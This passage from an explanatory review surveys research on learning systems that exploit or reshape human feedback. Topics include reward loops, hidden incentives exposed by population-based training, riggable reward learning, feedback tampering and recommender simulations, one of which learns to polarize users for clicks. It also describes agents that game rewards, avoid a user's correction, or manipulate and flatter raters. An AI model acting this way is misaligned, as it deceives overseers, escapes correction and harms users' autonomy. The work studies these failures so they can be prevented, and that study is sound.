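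Fifteen of the 39 people followed roughly the pattern the message theory predicts, rewarding right moves and punishing wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any move onto the path, even in the wrong direction, which neither theory predicted. They may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson. Their feedback creates an even simpler loop, because the dog earns a reward for walking in either direction.

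Loops might still disappear if trainers stop rewarding steps the dog has mastered, as the advantage account of feedback suggests. Ho and colleagues tested this with a scripted dog that improved and then performed perfectly for seven game days. The 41 trainers gradually reduced their rewards for correct steps, but on the twelfth day these rewards still averaged about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The dog then walked a six-step loop through the garden and back to the start. Total feedback for the loop was no longer clearly above zero, compared with +0.67 in a shorter version of the experiment with only two perfect days. Fading praise therefore reduced the reward for looping, but only after a long run of good behaviour that a dog exploiting the loop would never have shown.

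### Trainers who saw the loop and kept paying

The last set of experiments tested whether people correct a loop when a learner exploits it. In each of three studies, 180 people trained one of six learning programs for ten game days. Four of the programs maximized reward and two treated feedback as evidence. The learner appeared as a dog in two studies and as a four-year-old boy in the third.

People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but only the programs that treated feedback as evidence reliably learned to finish the task. The others tended to pace along the path collecting praise. Yet their trainers did not reduce the rewards for correct intermediate steps any more than other trainers did. In the first study, people gave slightly more reward to the programs that planned ahead, which were the hardest to teach.

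Ho and colleagues simulated a teacher who rewarded only arrival at the house and punished entering the garden or walking backwards. All six programs eventually learned the task from this teacher.

This can be reconciled with Knox and Stone's finding that trainers of far-sighted agents turned to punishment, because the two teams measured different things. Knox and Stone compared total reward with total punishment, while Ho and colleagues looked at the feedback for correct steps. A trainer could punish the dog more for turning back and still praise it for every step forward. Any changes that trainers made to their feedback in Ho and colleagues' studies were too small to stop the loops.

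The experiments provide stronger evidence that people create loops than of why they do. Ho and colleagues conclude that people mean their feedback as communication, but someone who thought of biscuits as incentives could also overlook a loop. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning commonly make this mistake. The strongest evidence for their view is that trainers kept rewarding intermediate steps after watching the learner exploit them, but these trainers may have seen the problem and not known how to fix it.

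### Myopic learning as a remedy

Designers had been using short horizons for years before anyone identified this problem. Knox and Stone found that programmers who write the reward themselves rarely choose a discount factor below 0.9. Among systems trained by people, however, Cobot had used 0.7, and Sophie and TAMER had also used values below 0.9. One project had used 0.99, but its agent acted every five milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only 13% of its value. Knox and Stone got some of these figures, which were unpublished, by writing to the researchers.

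A larger experiment supports the choice. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had 749 people train virtual dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at one end. The trainer had to teach the dog to head for the door from every tile. Because the dog started next to the door, the trainer first had to teach it to move away, then reverse that lesson. An ideal teacher who knew how the dog learned would need 11 steps on average, whatever the dog's discount factor, so any difference between discount factors came from how people taught.

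| Discount factor γ | Dogs that people trained successfully |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47–51% |
| 0.1 | 47% |
| 0.45 | 35–37% |
| 0.9 | 22–25% |

The ranges cover two versions of the task, one with and one without a display of how each possible reward would change the dog's preferences. The display did not make people significantly more successful. The fully myopic dogs were the easiest to teach, but people still failed with about half of them.

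Chuang and colleagues also tested dogs that treated feedback as evidence. People successfully trained only 26–33% of these, although the same approach worked best in Ho and colleagues' experiments. This is probably because the dogs gave old feedback as much weight as new, so the early rewards for walking away from the door counted against the later lesson. The myopic dogs mostly overwrote old feedback with new.

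Myopic learning makes more work for the trainer. A far-sighted agent can learn from a reward of +1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, because it can work out a route. With the same feedback, a fully myopic agent learns only what to do on the last step, so its trainer has to tell it what to do in every part of the world, which Knox and Stone call micromanaging. The agent also can't discover a better route than the one its trainer has in mind.

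### Tasks that never end

Knox and Stone's other remedy was to remove the penalty for finishing. They made the grid-world task continuing. When the robot reached the goal, the software moved it back to the start, and the robot's calculation of future reward included rewards after the move. In the invented example above, the path was worth 26 at γ = 0.99 because the rewards stopped at the goal. If the robot can walk the path repeatedly, the path is worth about 148, while the loop is still worth 50.

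This also deals with the trainer's generosity in a more general way. Suppose a trainer adds a constant $c$ to the reward for every step. In a continuing task with γ below 1, this adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every policy, so the best policy stays the same. In a task that ends after $T$ steps, it adds

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

which grows with $T$. A generous trainer is then paying the agent to take longer.

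Knox and Stone repeated the live experiment with a continuing task and 107 trainers, 20 to 23 at each discount factor. Success was now about equally high at every discount factor below 1, and highest at 0.99. According to them, this was the first time people had successfully trained an agent that looked far ahead.

The far-sighted agents also seem to have learned where the goal was, not just which way to turn. Knox and Stone blocked the usual route near the goal and tested the agents that had learned the task. Nine of 19 trained at γ = 0.99 found another route, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. Agents with different discount factors may have explored different parts of the grid during training, which could account for some of the difference.

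The remedy worked less well when the agent could not plan as thoroughly. A program can recalculate the value of every square when there are 30, but in a large world it has to focus on situations close to its current one. When Knox and Stone gave the robot a planner of this kind, it first reached the goal after an average of 272 steps, compared with 93 for the thorough planner. They suspect that the trainers' generosity was again the cause. Squares the robot had not considered started with a value of zero, while nearby squares had already gained value from praise. The robot therefore stayed near those squares, and the trainer could not reward it for going further.

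With this weaker planner, switching from an episodic to a continuing task did not clearly help in the grid world. It helped in Mountain Car, but performance still fell steadily at discount factors above 0.7. Knox and Stone recommended myopic learning for practical use and left far-sighted learning in continuing tasks to further research.

Better planning could also lead to worse results. Knox and Stone added a pit near the start of the grid, which trainers had to teach the robot to avoid. When the task ended at the goal or the pit, the weaker planner was significantly more likely than the thorough one to reach the goal ten times, probably because it was worse at finding loops. Ho and colleagues also found that people tended to be less successful at training programs that were better at maximizing reward. Improving the algorithm helps only if the behaviour that earns the most reward is also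 the behaviour the trainer wants.

### Exploiting a bias without influencing the trainer

The looping agents in Knox and Stone's experiments exploited a bias in their trainers' feedback, but they could not plan to change that feedback. Each agent planned with a reward model that had only two inputs, the agent's situation and its action. The model assigned a fixed reward to each combination and left out the trainer's mood, patience and standards, so the agent could not choose an action for its effect on them. When live trainers changed their feedback, the software updated the model, but the agent then planned as if the new rewards would last forever.

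A continuing task guards against loops by making it worth more to reach the goal than to circle, but an agent that could make its trainer more generous in the future would still gain by doing so. Myopic learning guards against both loops and this influence on the trainer.

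## When does a learner gain by changing the people who rate it?

A learner gains by changing its raters if the change makes them easier to please and if the training method gives the learner credit for the higher ratings that follow.

Krueger and colleagues introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for a change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. Many shifts have other causes, such as the snow that may make a program trained to predict car crashes in summer do badly in winter. If the program warns drivers and they brake in time, the drop in crashes is a welcome case of ADS. Lee and Zrnic (2026) point out in *Partially Performative Prediction* that real shifts are usually a mixture, because the world changes both on its own and in response to the model. A chatbot's users might grow fonder of praise because of the chatbot or because of something else in their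 lives, and their ratings could look the same either way.

### Changing who rates and changing what they like

Let $x$ stand for the type of user who turns up. The average rating is then

$$\sum_x P(x)\; \mathbb{E}[\text{rating} \mid x]$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of users of type $x$ and the other factor is the average rating they give. A system can raise the total through either factor. If an inflammatory news outlet drives away its moderate readers, $P(x)$ changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. If the same readers come to like different things, the ratings they give to the same stories change, which is concept shift. Krueger and colleagues' example is fake news. People who have seen a false story once find it more believable afterwards, and are presumably more interested in stories like it.

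An incentive to cause either shift can exist without training revealing it to the learner. Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", a programmer's term for small checks on a single component, to find out which training methods reveal it. Both are so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive its training reveals. The learner passes each test if it ignores the chance to make its own future easier.

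### A wrong guess that makes the next problem easier

In the first test, the program guesses two numbers at every step, $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$. The environment then draws the true values $y_1$ and $y_2$ from bell curves centred on zero. The program's loss is its squared error, so the best guess for each number is zero.

The second number always has a variance of 1. The variance of the first depends on a hidden switch $s$: it is $\sigma^2$ when $s = 1$ and zero when $s = 0$, in which case $y_1$ is exactly zero and easy to guess. The program controls the switch without being told so. If it guesses $\hat{y}_2 > 0.5$, the switch is at 0 on the next step, and otherwise it is at 1. (The paper's introduction swaps the two labels, but its formal definition and its plots have the second guess easing the first target.)

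| Guesses, repeated at every step | Expected error on $y_1$ | Expected error on $y_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both zero | $\sigma^2$ | 1 | $1 + \sigma^2$ |
| Zero, and just above 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The learner therefore does better in the long run by making the wrong guess whenever $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25. This corresponds to serving users slightly worse now in a way that makes them more predictable later.

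Ordinary training does not find this trick. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, moves each guess in the direction that would have reduced the error just made. For the second guess, the average slope of that error is $2\hat{y}_2$, so the method pushes every guess above zero back down. The incentive exists, but this method does not reveal it because the calculation leaves out the next position of the switch.

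### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The second test uses reinforcement learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this test, the agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
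|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 1/2 more reward on the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating gives a higher return if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so a properly myopic agent should defect, and doing so passes the test. Cooperating fails it because the agent gives up reward now to put the environment into a state that gives more reward later. An agent would do the same to make a user easier to please.

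The ordinary algorithm, a method called REINFORCE that makes rewarded actions more likely, almost always passed.

### How an outer loop reveals the incentive

Results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. Every $T$ steps, it compares the learners' scores on the most recent step, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Developers use such outer loops to avoid tuning the settings by hand.

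Each learner still ignores the future, but the outer loop's copying step rewards learners for what happened earlier in the interval. Suppose a learner happens to guess above 0.5, or to cooperate, just before the final step. That makes its final step easier, so it scores well and the outer loop copies it, along with whatever behavior produced the move. Large populations failed more often, because at least one of their learners is likely to make such a move by chance. Populations with short intervals also failed more often, because short intervals allow more rounds of copying. The performance measure was the same as before.

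Population-based training failed even when the interval was a single step, so a longer time horizon cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also picks up a correlation, in that a learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago and is earning the benefit when the learners are compared. In their example, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. On the next step the original defector earns −1/2, because its previous action was a defection, while its copy earns 1/2. With the payoffs above, both defectors earn −1/2 a step later, and the three cooperators, still earning 0, start to replace them.

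Two control experiments tested the explanations separately. In one, an outer loop used reinforcement learning to raise the total reward over the last $T$ steps. It led to cooperation only when $T$ was above 1, as expected if the longer time horizon was responsible. The other had no outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, again with γ at 0. An agent that mostly repeats its previous move gets −1/2 after most of its defections and 0 after most of its cooperative moves, so it can credit its current move with a reward that its previous move earned. Ten of 30 agents ended up cooperating most of the time, and the pattern persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. This happened only when agents started with an artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and a cooperative previous move. Without that start, they always learned to defect.

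Setting γ to 0 is therefore not enough to make a system myopic. A company might train several chatbots on immediate ratings, compare a month of ratings from each chatbot's users, and build on the one rated highest. This process is also an outer loop, and it would favour a version that happened to make its users easier to please.

### Stable models and optimal models

Research on performative prediction, which studies models whose predictions change what they predict, gives a more general account of why ordinary training passes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the process as a loop in which developers optimize a model and its deployment then shifts the data. If $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss, there are two different things one might look for:

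$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(z;\theta) \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) defines a stable model as the best one for the data it produces, so those data give no reason to change it. An optimal model is the one with the lowest loss once its effect on the data is counted too. In the guessing test, two zeros are stable, because they leave the switch at 1 and zero is still the best guess there. When $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25, the optimum is instead the deliberate wrong guess. In the prisoner's dilemma, constant defection is stable and constant cooperation is optimal.

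*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms, called "no-regret" algorithms, converges to stability. Their average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and for simple losses such as squared error they include standard forms of gradient descent. Theory would therefore predict a pass on the guessing test.

But stability can mean worse performance. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) surveys methods that estimate how deployment shifts the data and then account for that shift when optimizing. Such a method would fail Krueger and colleagues' tests by design. Optimizing in this way is desirable for a collision warning but worrying for a chatbot scored on thumbs-up, although the mathematics is the same.

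### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which runs one copy of the environment per learner and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates at one step leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. The outer loop compares learners with one another, so cooperating only helps a competitor.

Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, no run with context swapping produced mostly cooperative behaviour.

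Swapping assumes that the copies are similar and do not affect each other. With live users, developers would have to keep moving people between versions of a product, and they might talk to each other. Swapping also did not help in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, where the copies drifted apart.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

In both unit tests the scoring rule is fixed, and the learner gains by making its inputs easier. A system that learns from live ratings also has to learn what people want while acting on what it has learned so far. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines what can go wrong when an agent learns its reward function while maximizing it.

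Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, since banking is the easier goal. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking and can get the easier goal by choosing to ask the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable. In simplified form, a process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent expects to learn,

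$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid h],$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Here $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, and $R$ is the reward function learned from it. Honest inquiry has this property, because an investigator can't expect in advance that the evidence will point a particular way.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse its goal. The process is unriggable because the agent has a one-half chance of ending up wanting white to win, whatever it chooses. But if it reverses the goal, it only has to lose, which is much easier. To rule this out, Armstrong and colleagues define a stricter property. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that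 the agent's actions can reveal but not change. The child's question meets this standard if the parents are certain to agree.

They showed the consequences with agents in a small grid, where each move lowers the reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared a standard agent with one whose learning process was uninfluenceable.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent did | Its reward by the correct standard | The uninfluenceable agent's reward |
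|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walked to the mother for an answer it could predict, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asked the father, who was nearer | 2.45 on average | 5.0 on average |

The agent in the middle row most resembles a system that avoids criticism. Until it asked, it treated both careers as equally likely to be right, so it valued the money at half of 10. An answer would have left it with the harder goal. In the first row, the agent made a useless trip that lowered its reward under both possible goals. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that maximizes expected reward never makes such a sacrifice if its process is unriggable. They also prove that for any riggable process, the agent would make one under some relabelling of the goals.

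Their remedy is to have the agent pursue the reward function it would have learned under a fixed default policy. They compare this to an agent told to follow whatever instruction an envelope will contain in an hour. The agent can write that instruction itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if it is told to follow what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on.

With live ratings, nobody observes what users would have said if the model had not influenced them. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", so developers who want an uninfluenceable design must settle a great deal beforehand. Live feedback is attractive largely because it lets them avoid doing so.

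### Feedback tampering and causal diagrams

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) define feedback tampering as an agent improperly influencing how people train or update its reward function. They distinguish this from exploiting a badly designed reward. By this definition, Knox and Stone's robots were not tampering when they walked in circles for praise.

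Their method is to draw a causal influence diagram, with arrows from the agent's decisions to whatever those decisions can affect, and from there to the reward. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if it lies on a path from a decision to a reward. For a system trained on ratings, one such path is

$$\text{action} \;\to\; \text{user's standards} \;\to\; \text{rating}$$

If a designer removes every path of this kind, the incentive is gone, however capable the agent is. A remaining path does not prove that the incentive exists, because an arrow in the diagram marks only a possible influence, which may be zero. *MONA* (2025) uses the same criterion to compare ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent may have an incentive to control every later state, with a method that limits the incentive to the current step.

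Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with the example of an agent that should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. A programming error rewards rocks instead. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the error. On two other squares, the agent can change the reward settings itself. An ideal reward maximizer sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything.

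One alternative is an agent that judges its plans by its current reward function, so it gains nothing from later having one that gives higher rewards. If this agent takes into account that a correction would change its future behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, since a corrected agent would stop. If it plans as though its reward function will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings, and it ends up collecting diamonds. Knox and Stone's robots planned in this second way.

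These guarantees rest on assumptions that fit a reward function stored in a computer better than one in a person's head. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. But a user's standards also influence whether she comes back and what she asks for, so an agent could have a reason to change them even if it judged the results by her old standards.

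A model can also distort feedback while its raters' standards stay the same. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model so that, on prompts containing the words "can you", its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its poor answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the winner mentioned AI, while in 0.12% only the loser did. Human judges showed a similar pattern. When answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so its rankings did not favor the word itself. But the reward model trained on those rankings gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 77% of such pairs. Further training on these preferences raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to 100%.

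This shows that the model can influence the feedback process, because its answers determine which comparisons the raters make. It is not evidence that a model would learn to exploit this influence. Hahm and colleagues built in the link between quality and the word, and the bias did not grow when they removed it.

### Whose standards should count?

Carroll and colleagues examined eight ways designers might try to avoid the problem by deciding which version of the user the system should serve, and found flaws in each.

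They add a variable $\theta$ to the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning. It stands for everything about a person that affects how they judge the system, such as beliefs, tastes and mood. The system's action $a$ in state $s$ can change both the state and the person, and $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ is the probability that they become $s'$ and $\theta'$. The reward $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ depends on the value of $\theta$ when the person judges.

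In their central example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his natural state, Bob rates this at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further doses at +100 each. If leaving Bob alone is worth 0, then by his ratings at the time, influencing him for $n$ steps is worth

$$-100 + 100(n-1)$$

This lowers total reward over one step, makes no difference over two and raises it over three or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose a person has two possible sets of standards and cannot return to the original set after changing. If the system can get more reward per step on average after the change, then over a long enough horizon its best policy is always to cause the change, because the extra reward eventually outweighs any one-off loss.

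| Whose standards score each step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at that moment | The system gains by making them easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | The system can gain by any change that wins approval afterwards |
| The person's at the start | Early views become locked in |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help them improve on that course, and may still influence them |
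| The person's at that moment, with influence forbidden | Often the system can do nothing |
| The person's at that moment, looking only one step ahead | Influence that pays at once remains, and the system is less capable |
| One set chosen by the designer | Someone has to decide which set is right |
| Every set the person could come to have | Often the system can do nothing |

A system can still do harm if it uses the person's original standards, though these seem the safest choice because the system gains nothing from new ones. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will bring him back if he begins to have doubts. Asking him again later may not help, since he will say he is happy as he is. Original standards don't always prevent influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which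 Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he would be miserable.

Standard RLHF can be compared to scoring an answer by the standards a person holds at the end of the interaction, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. Anything in the answer that wins them over counts in its favour, including flattery or an air of authority. A learner scored this way can gain by changing a rater's standards even if it plans only one step ahead, because the rater uses the changed standards to score the answer.

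Myopic learning is a weaker safeguard than the experiments with loops suggest, because some kinds of influence raise the reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but loses readers' trust later, so a system that looks further ahead would use less of it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Whether a shorter horizon helps depends on how soon the influence raises the reward.

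### Influence that people welcome

One objection to this line of work is that people often want to be influenced. A student hires a tutor to think differently. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further and argue that no system can leave preferences alone. They draw on decades of psychology suggesting that people partly form their preferences as they act, use tools and answer questions. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. If asking people what they want changes the answer, there may be no untouched preference for a system to respect. Researchers also influence raters on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) is about getting people to give comparisons that fit the model a learning algorithm assumes.

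Much of this objection doesn't apply to Krueger and colleagues' approach, because they want to hide an incentive rather than forbid an effect. A tutoring program with no incentive to change its students' tastes can still change them by teaching well. Giving the program an incentive to keep tastes fixed would be different, and they think it is often worse, because the program would then have a reason to withhold a good argument.

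The objection is more damaging to definitions that need a baseline. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened if the system had done nothing, and concede that this baseline can be hard to specify for a real product. They advise designers to be more cautious when they cannot specify it. That is reasonable, but it leaves the amount of influence unmeasured where people disagree about it most.

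Even if much influence is good, a rating does not show whether a particular influence was good or bad. A student who has understood algebra and one who only feels cleverer may both press thumbs-up. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses a similar problem with people whose moral judgments shift between sessions. If the later judgments come from more thought, a system should follow them, but if people had stopped considering all the information, it might do better to keep to the earlier ones. Developers need to know why the judgments changed to tell which has happened. Kanwal and Tran would judge a system by whether people endorse the changes it causes on reflection and whether those changes rest on good information, which a rating alone cannot establish either.

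Carroll and colleagues propose a rule, corresponding to the last row of the table, that avoids judging which influence is legitimate. The system may influence someone only if every version of that person, before or after the influence, would consider the result at least as good as having no system. A tutor could pass if the student would be glad of the lessons both before and after taking them. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that where this happens, designers should ask whether to build the system.

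## Would a recommender system learn to change its users' tastes?

A recommender system can change its users' tastes without learning to do so. If people come to like what they see often, a system that shows them more of what they already like will strengthen those tastes as a by-product. The system has learned to change tastes only if its training favoured certain recommendations because of the changes they caused. A change in users' tastes caused by the system is called an induced preference shift, whether or not the system learned to cause it.

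Researchers use simulated users to tell the two cases apart because they can't observe a real person's tastes directly, and testing manipulative recommenders on the public would be risky. But they have to specify how recommendations affect a simulated user, so they assume part of the answer in every such study.

### Drift without planning

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a single user and 100 items, of which the system shows five at a time. A number $\mu$ describes the user's interest in an item, and the chance of a click is

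$$\phi(\mu) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu}}$$

so an interest of zero gives an even chance. If the user clicks, interest in that item rises by a small step $\delta$, which differs between items. If the user ignores the item, interest falls by the same amount. The expected change is therefore

$$\delta\,\phi(\mu) - \delta\,[1-\phi(\mu)] = \delta\,[2\phi(\mu) - 1]$$

For a positive step, this is above zero when the user likes the item and below zero when they dislike it, so mild likes and dislikes both tend to get stronger. Jiang and colleagues prove that under fairly weak conditions, interest in an item that the system keeps showing will move without limit. Their user model therefore guarantees drift, and the simulation tests only how quickly different recommenders produce it.

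They compared five recommenders over 5,000 rounds. One chose items at random, and two were standard learning algorithms that balance showing items with good click records against trying items they have rarely shown. The fourth, the "Oracle", was given the user's exact current interest in each item and showed the top five. The fifth, the "Optimal Oracle", was given the step sizes instead and showed the items whose appeal would grow fastest.

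The user's tastes changed fastest under the Optimal Oracle, followed by the Oracle, the two learning algorithms and random choice, in that order. Under every recommender except the random one, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five.

The Oracle doesn't look ahead, so the drift it causes is a by-product. Its predictions are perfect, so greater accuracy does not prevent drift and can speed it up. The Optimal Oracle chooses items for their effect on the user, and this earns it the most clicks in the long run. The simulation therefore contains an incentive to change tastes. But Jiang and colleagues programmed the Optimal Oracle by hand, so their results do not show that a learner would discover its strategy.

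They found that a steady supply of new items reduced drift in the user's tastes, because the system could repeat items less often. When the pool of items grew at a constant rate, drift stopped under random choice and both learning algorithms. It continued under the two oracles, which kept recommending the same items. With a fixed pool, even random recommendations slowly changed the user's tastes.

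### A news feed that loses most of its readers

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site in which both the readers' interests and the mix of readers can change. There are ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user of some type $x$ arrives, the recommender puts one type of article $\hat{y}$ in the top position, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. The chance that type $x$ arrives is proportional to $e^{g_x}$, where $g_x$ is that type's loyalty to the site. After each visit, loyalty and interest change as follows:

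$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\,W_{x,\hat{y}} \qquad\qquad W_{x,\hat{y}} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat{y}} + 0.003$$

Here $W_{x,\hat{y}}$ is the type's interest in the top article. The software then rescales all of that type's interests, so when interest in one subject grows, interest in the others shrinks.

These rules quickly favour some readers over others. If a type's interest in the top article is close to the maximum of 1, each visit adds about 0.03 to its loyalty. After a hundred such visits, that type is about 20 times as likely to visit as one whose loyalty has not changed.

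The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Its training did not reward it for making later clicks easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 networks side by side, each with its own copy of the readership. They did this with and without population-based training, an outer loop that selected networks for accuracy every ten steps. The same method had revealed hidden incentives in their simpler tests.

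The readership and its interests drifted even without the outer loop. With the loop, the networks became accurate sooner, the readership and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The readership typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

An accurate recommender might cause more drift because it shows people more of what they like, as Jiang and colleagues' Oracle did. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared networks at the same level of accuracy. The networks with the outer loop caused less drift below about 60% accuracy and more drift above it. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong predictors could take advantage of the incentive.

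This is evidence that selection added to the drift, but the comparison is imperfect. A uniform readership is easier to predict, so accuracy in this simulation is partly a result of drift. Two networks with equal accuracy may have reached it at different times and with different readers. The pattern also appeared only when the site began with a fairly even mix of readers and loyalty changed faster than interests.

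Context swapping, which rotates learners among copies of the environment, had worked well in the simpler tests. Here it did not clearly change the drift under population-based training, and it slowed learning in the networks trained without that outer loop. The 20 copies of the readership started out identical but grew apart, so a network that had adapted to one readership was repeatedly moved to others with different tastes. Krueger and colleagues concluded that context swapping does not suit this kind of setting. A company that rotated recommenders among groups of real users could face the same problem.

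### A program that polarizes users before pleasing them

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a program that planned ahead, with a discount factor γ of 0.999. They wanted to know whether it would learn "user tampering", which means changing users' opinions to get more engagement from them later.

By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. Jiang and colleagues' Oracle is therefore not tampering, because it would show the user's current favourites in either case.

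The simulated feed shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The recommender gets a reward of 1 for each click. A user's chance of clicking depends on the source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The recommender trains on five users, ranging from strong left to strong right.

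Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing posts from the other side makes partisan users more partisan, based on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their simulation multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 75%. Left-wing posts likewise raise right-wing users' chance of clicking on right-wing posts.

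Tampering can get the program more clicks. If the factor is always 1.1 and the program shows the strong left user only left-wing posts, it can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it shows seven right-wing posts first, it can expect only 0.7 clicks from those, but they raise the chance of a click on a left-wing post to the 75% maximum. The other 23 posts, all left-wing, then bring about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

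Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy, given enough training. With left-wing users, the program settled on a strategy in three stages:

| Part of the session | Posts the program mostly showed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | Centrist and left-wing | Reveals which side the user is on |
| Second quarter | Right-wing | Makes the user more partisan |
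| Second half | Left-wing | Collects clicks from the more partisan user |

It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrist posts to the centrist, whose preferences it could not affect. It also used the three stages on new users whose click rates had not appeared in training.

The program received only counts of how many posts it had shown from each source and how many of them the user had clicked. It had no access to users' opinions, but these counts were enough for it to learn that clicks on left-wing posts become more likely after a series of right-wing ones. Withholding information about users' politics would therefore not have prevented the strategy.

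The learned strategy is good evidence of tampering, although it is less direct than the comparison in the definition. A program that could not affect preferences would gain little from continuing to show right-wing posts to someone it had already identified as left-wing. The program learned whom to polarize, when to start and when to stop, but the polarizing effect of opposing posts was an assumption. If such posts had made users more moderate, the program would have gained nothing from using them this way.

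The strategy also had little advantage. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a crude rule earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first ten posts and then sticking to whichever source had the best click rate. This worries them, because training kept producing the manipulative policy even though a safer one was nearly as good. But the crude rule also polarizes the user by accident, because its ten random posts include about three from the opposing side. The comparison therefore does not show how well a recommender would do if it left users' opinions alone.

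One proposed remedy is to score recommendations by a model of what the user already likes, instead of by actual clicks. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user. But if someone became interested in politics on their own, the system would keep offering little of it because its model was out of date. A designer therefore needs some way to separate the changes a system causes from those that would have happened anyway.

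### Measuring drift against a baseline

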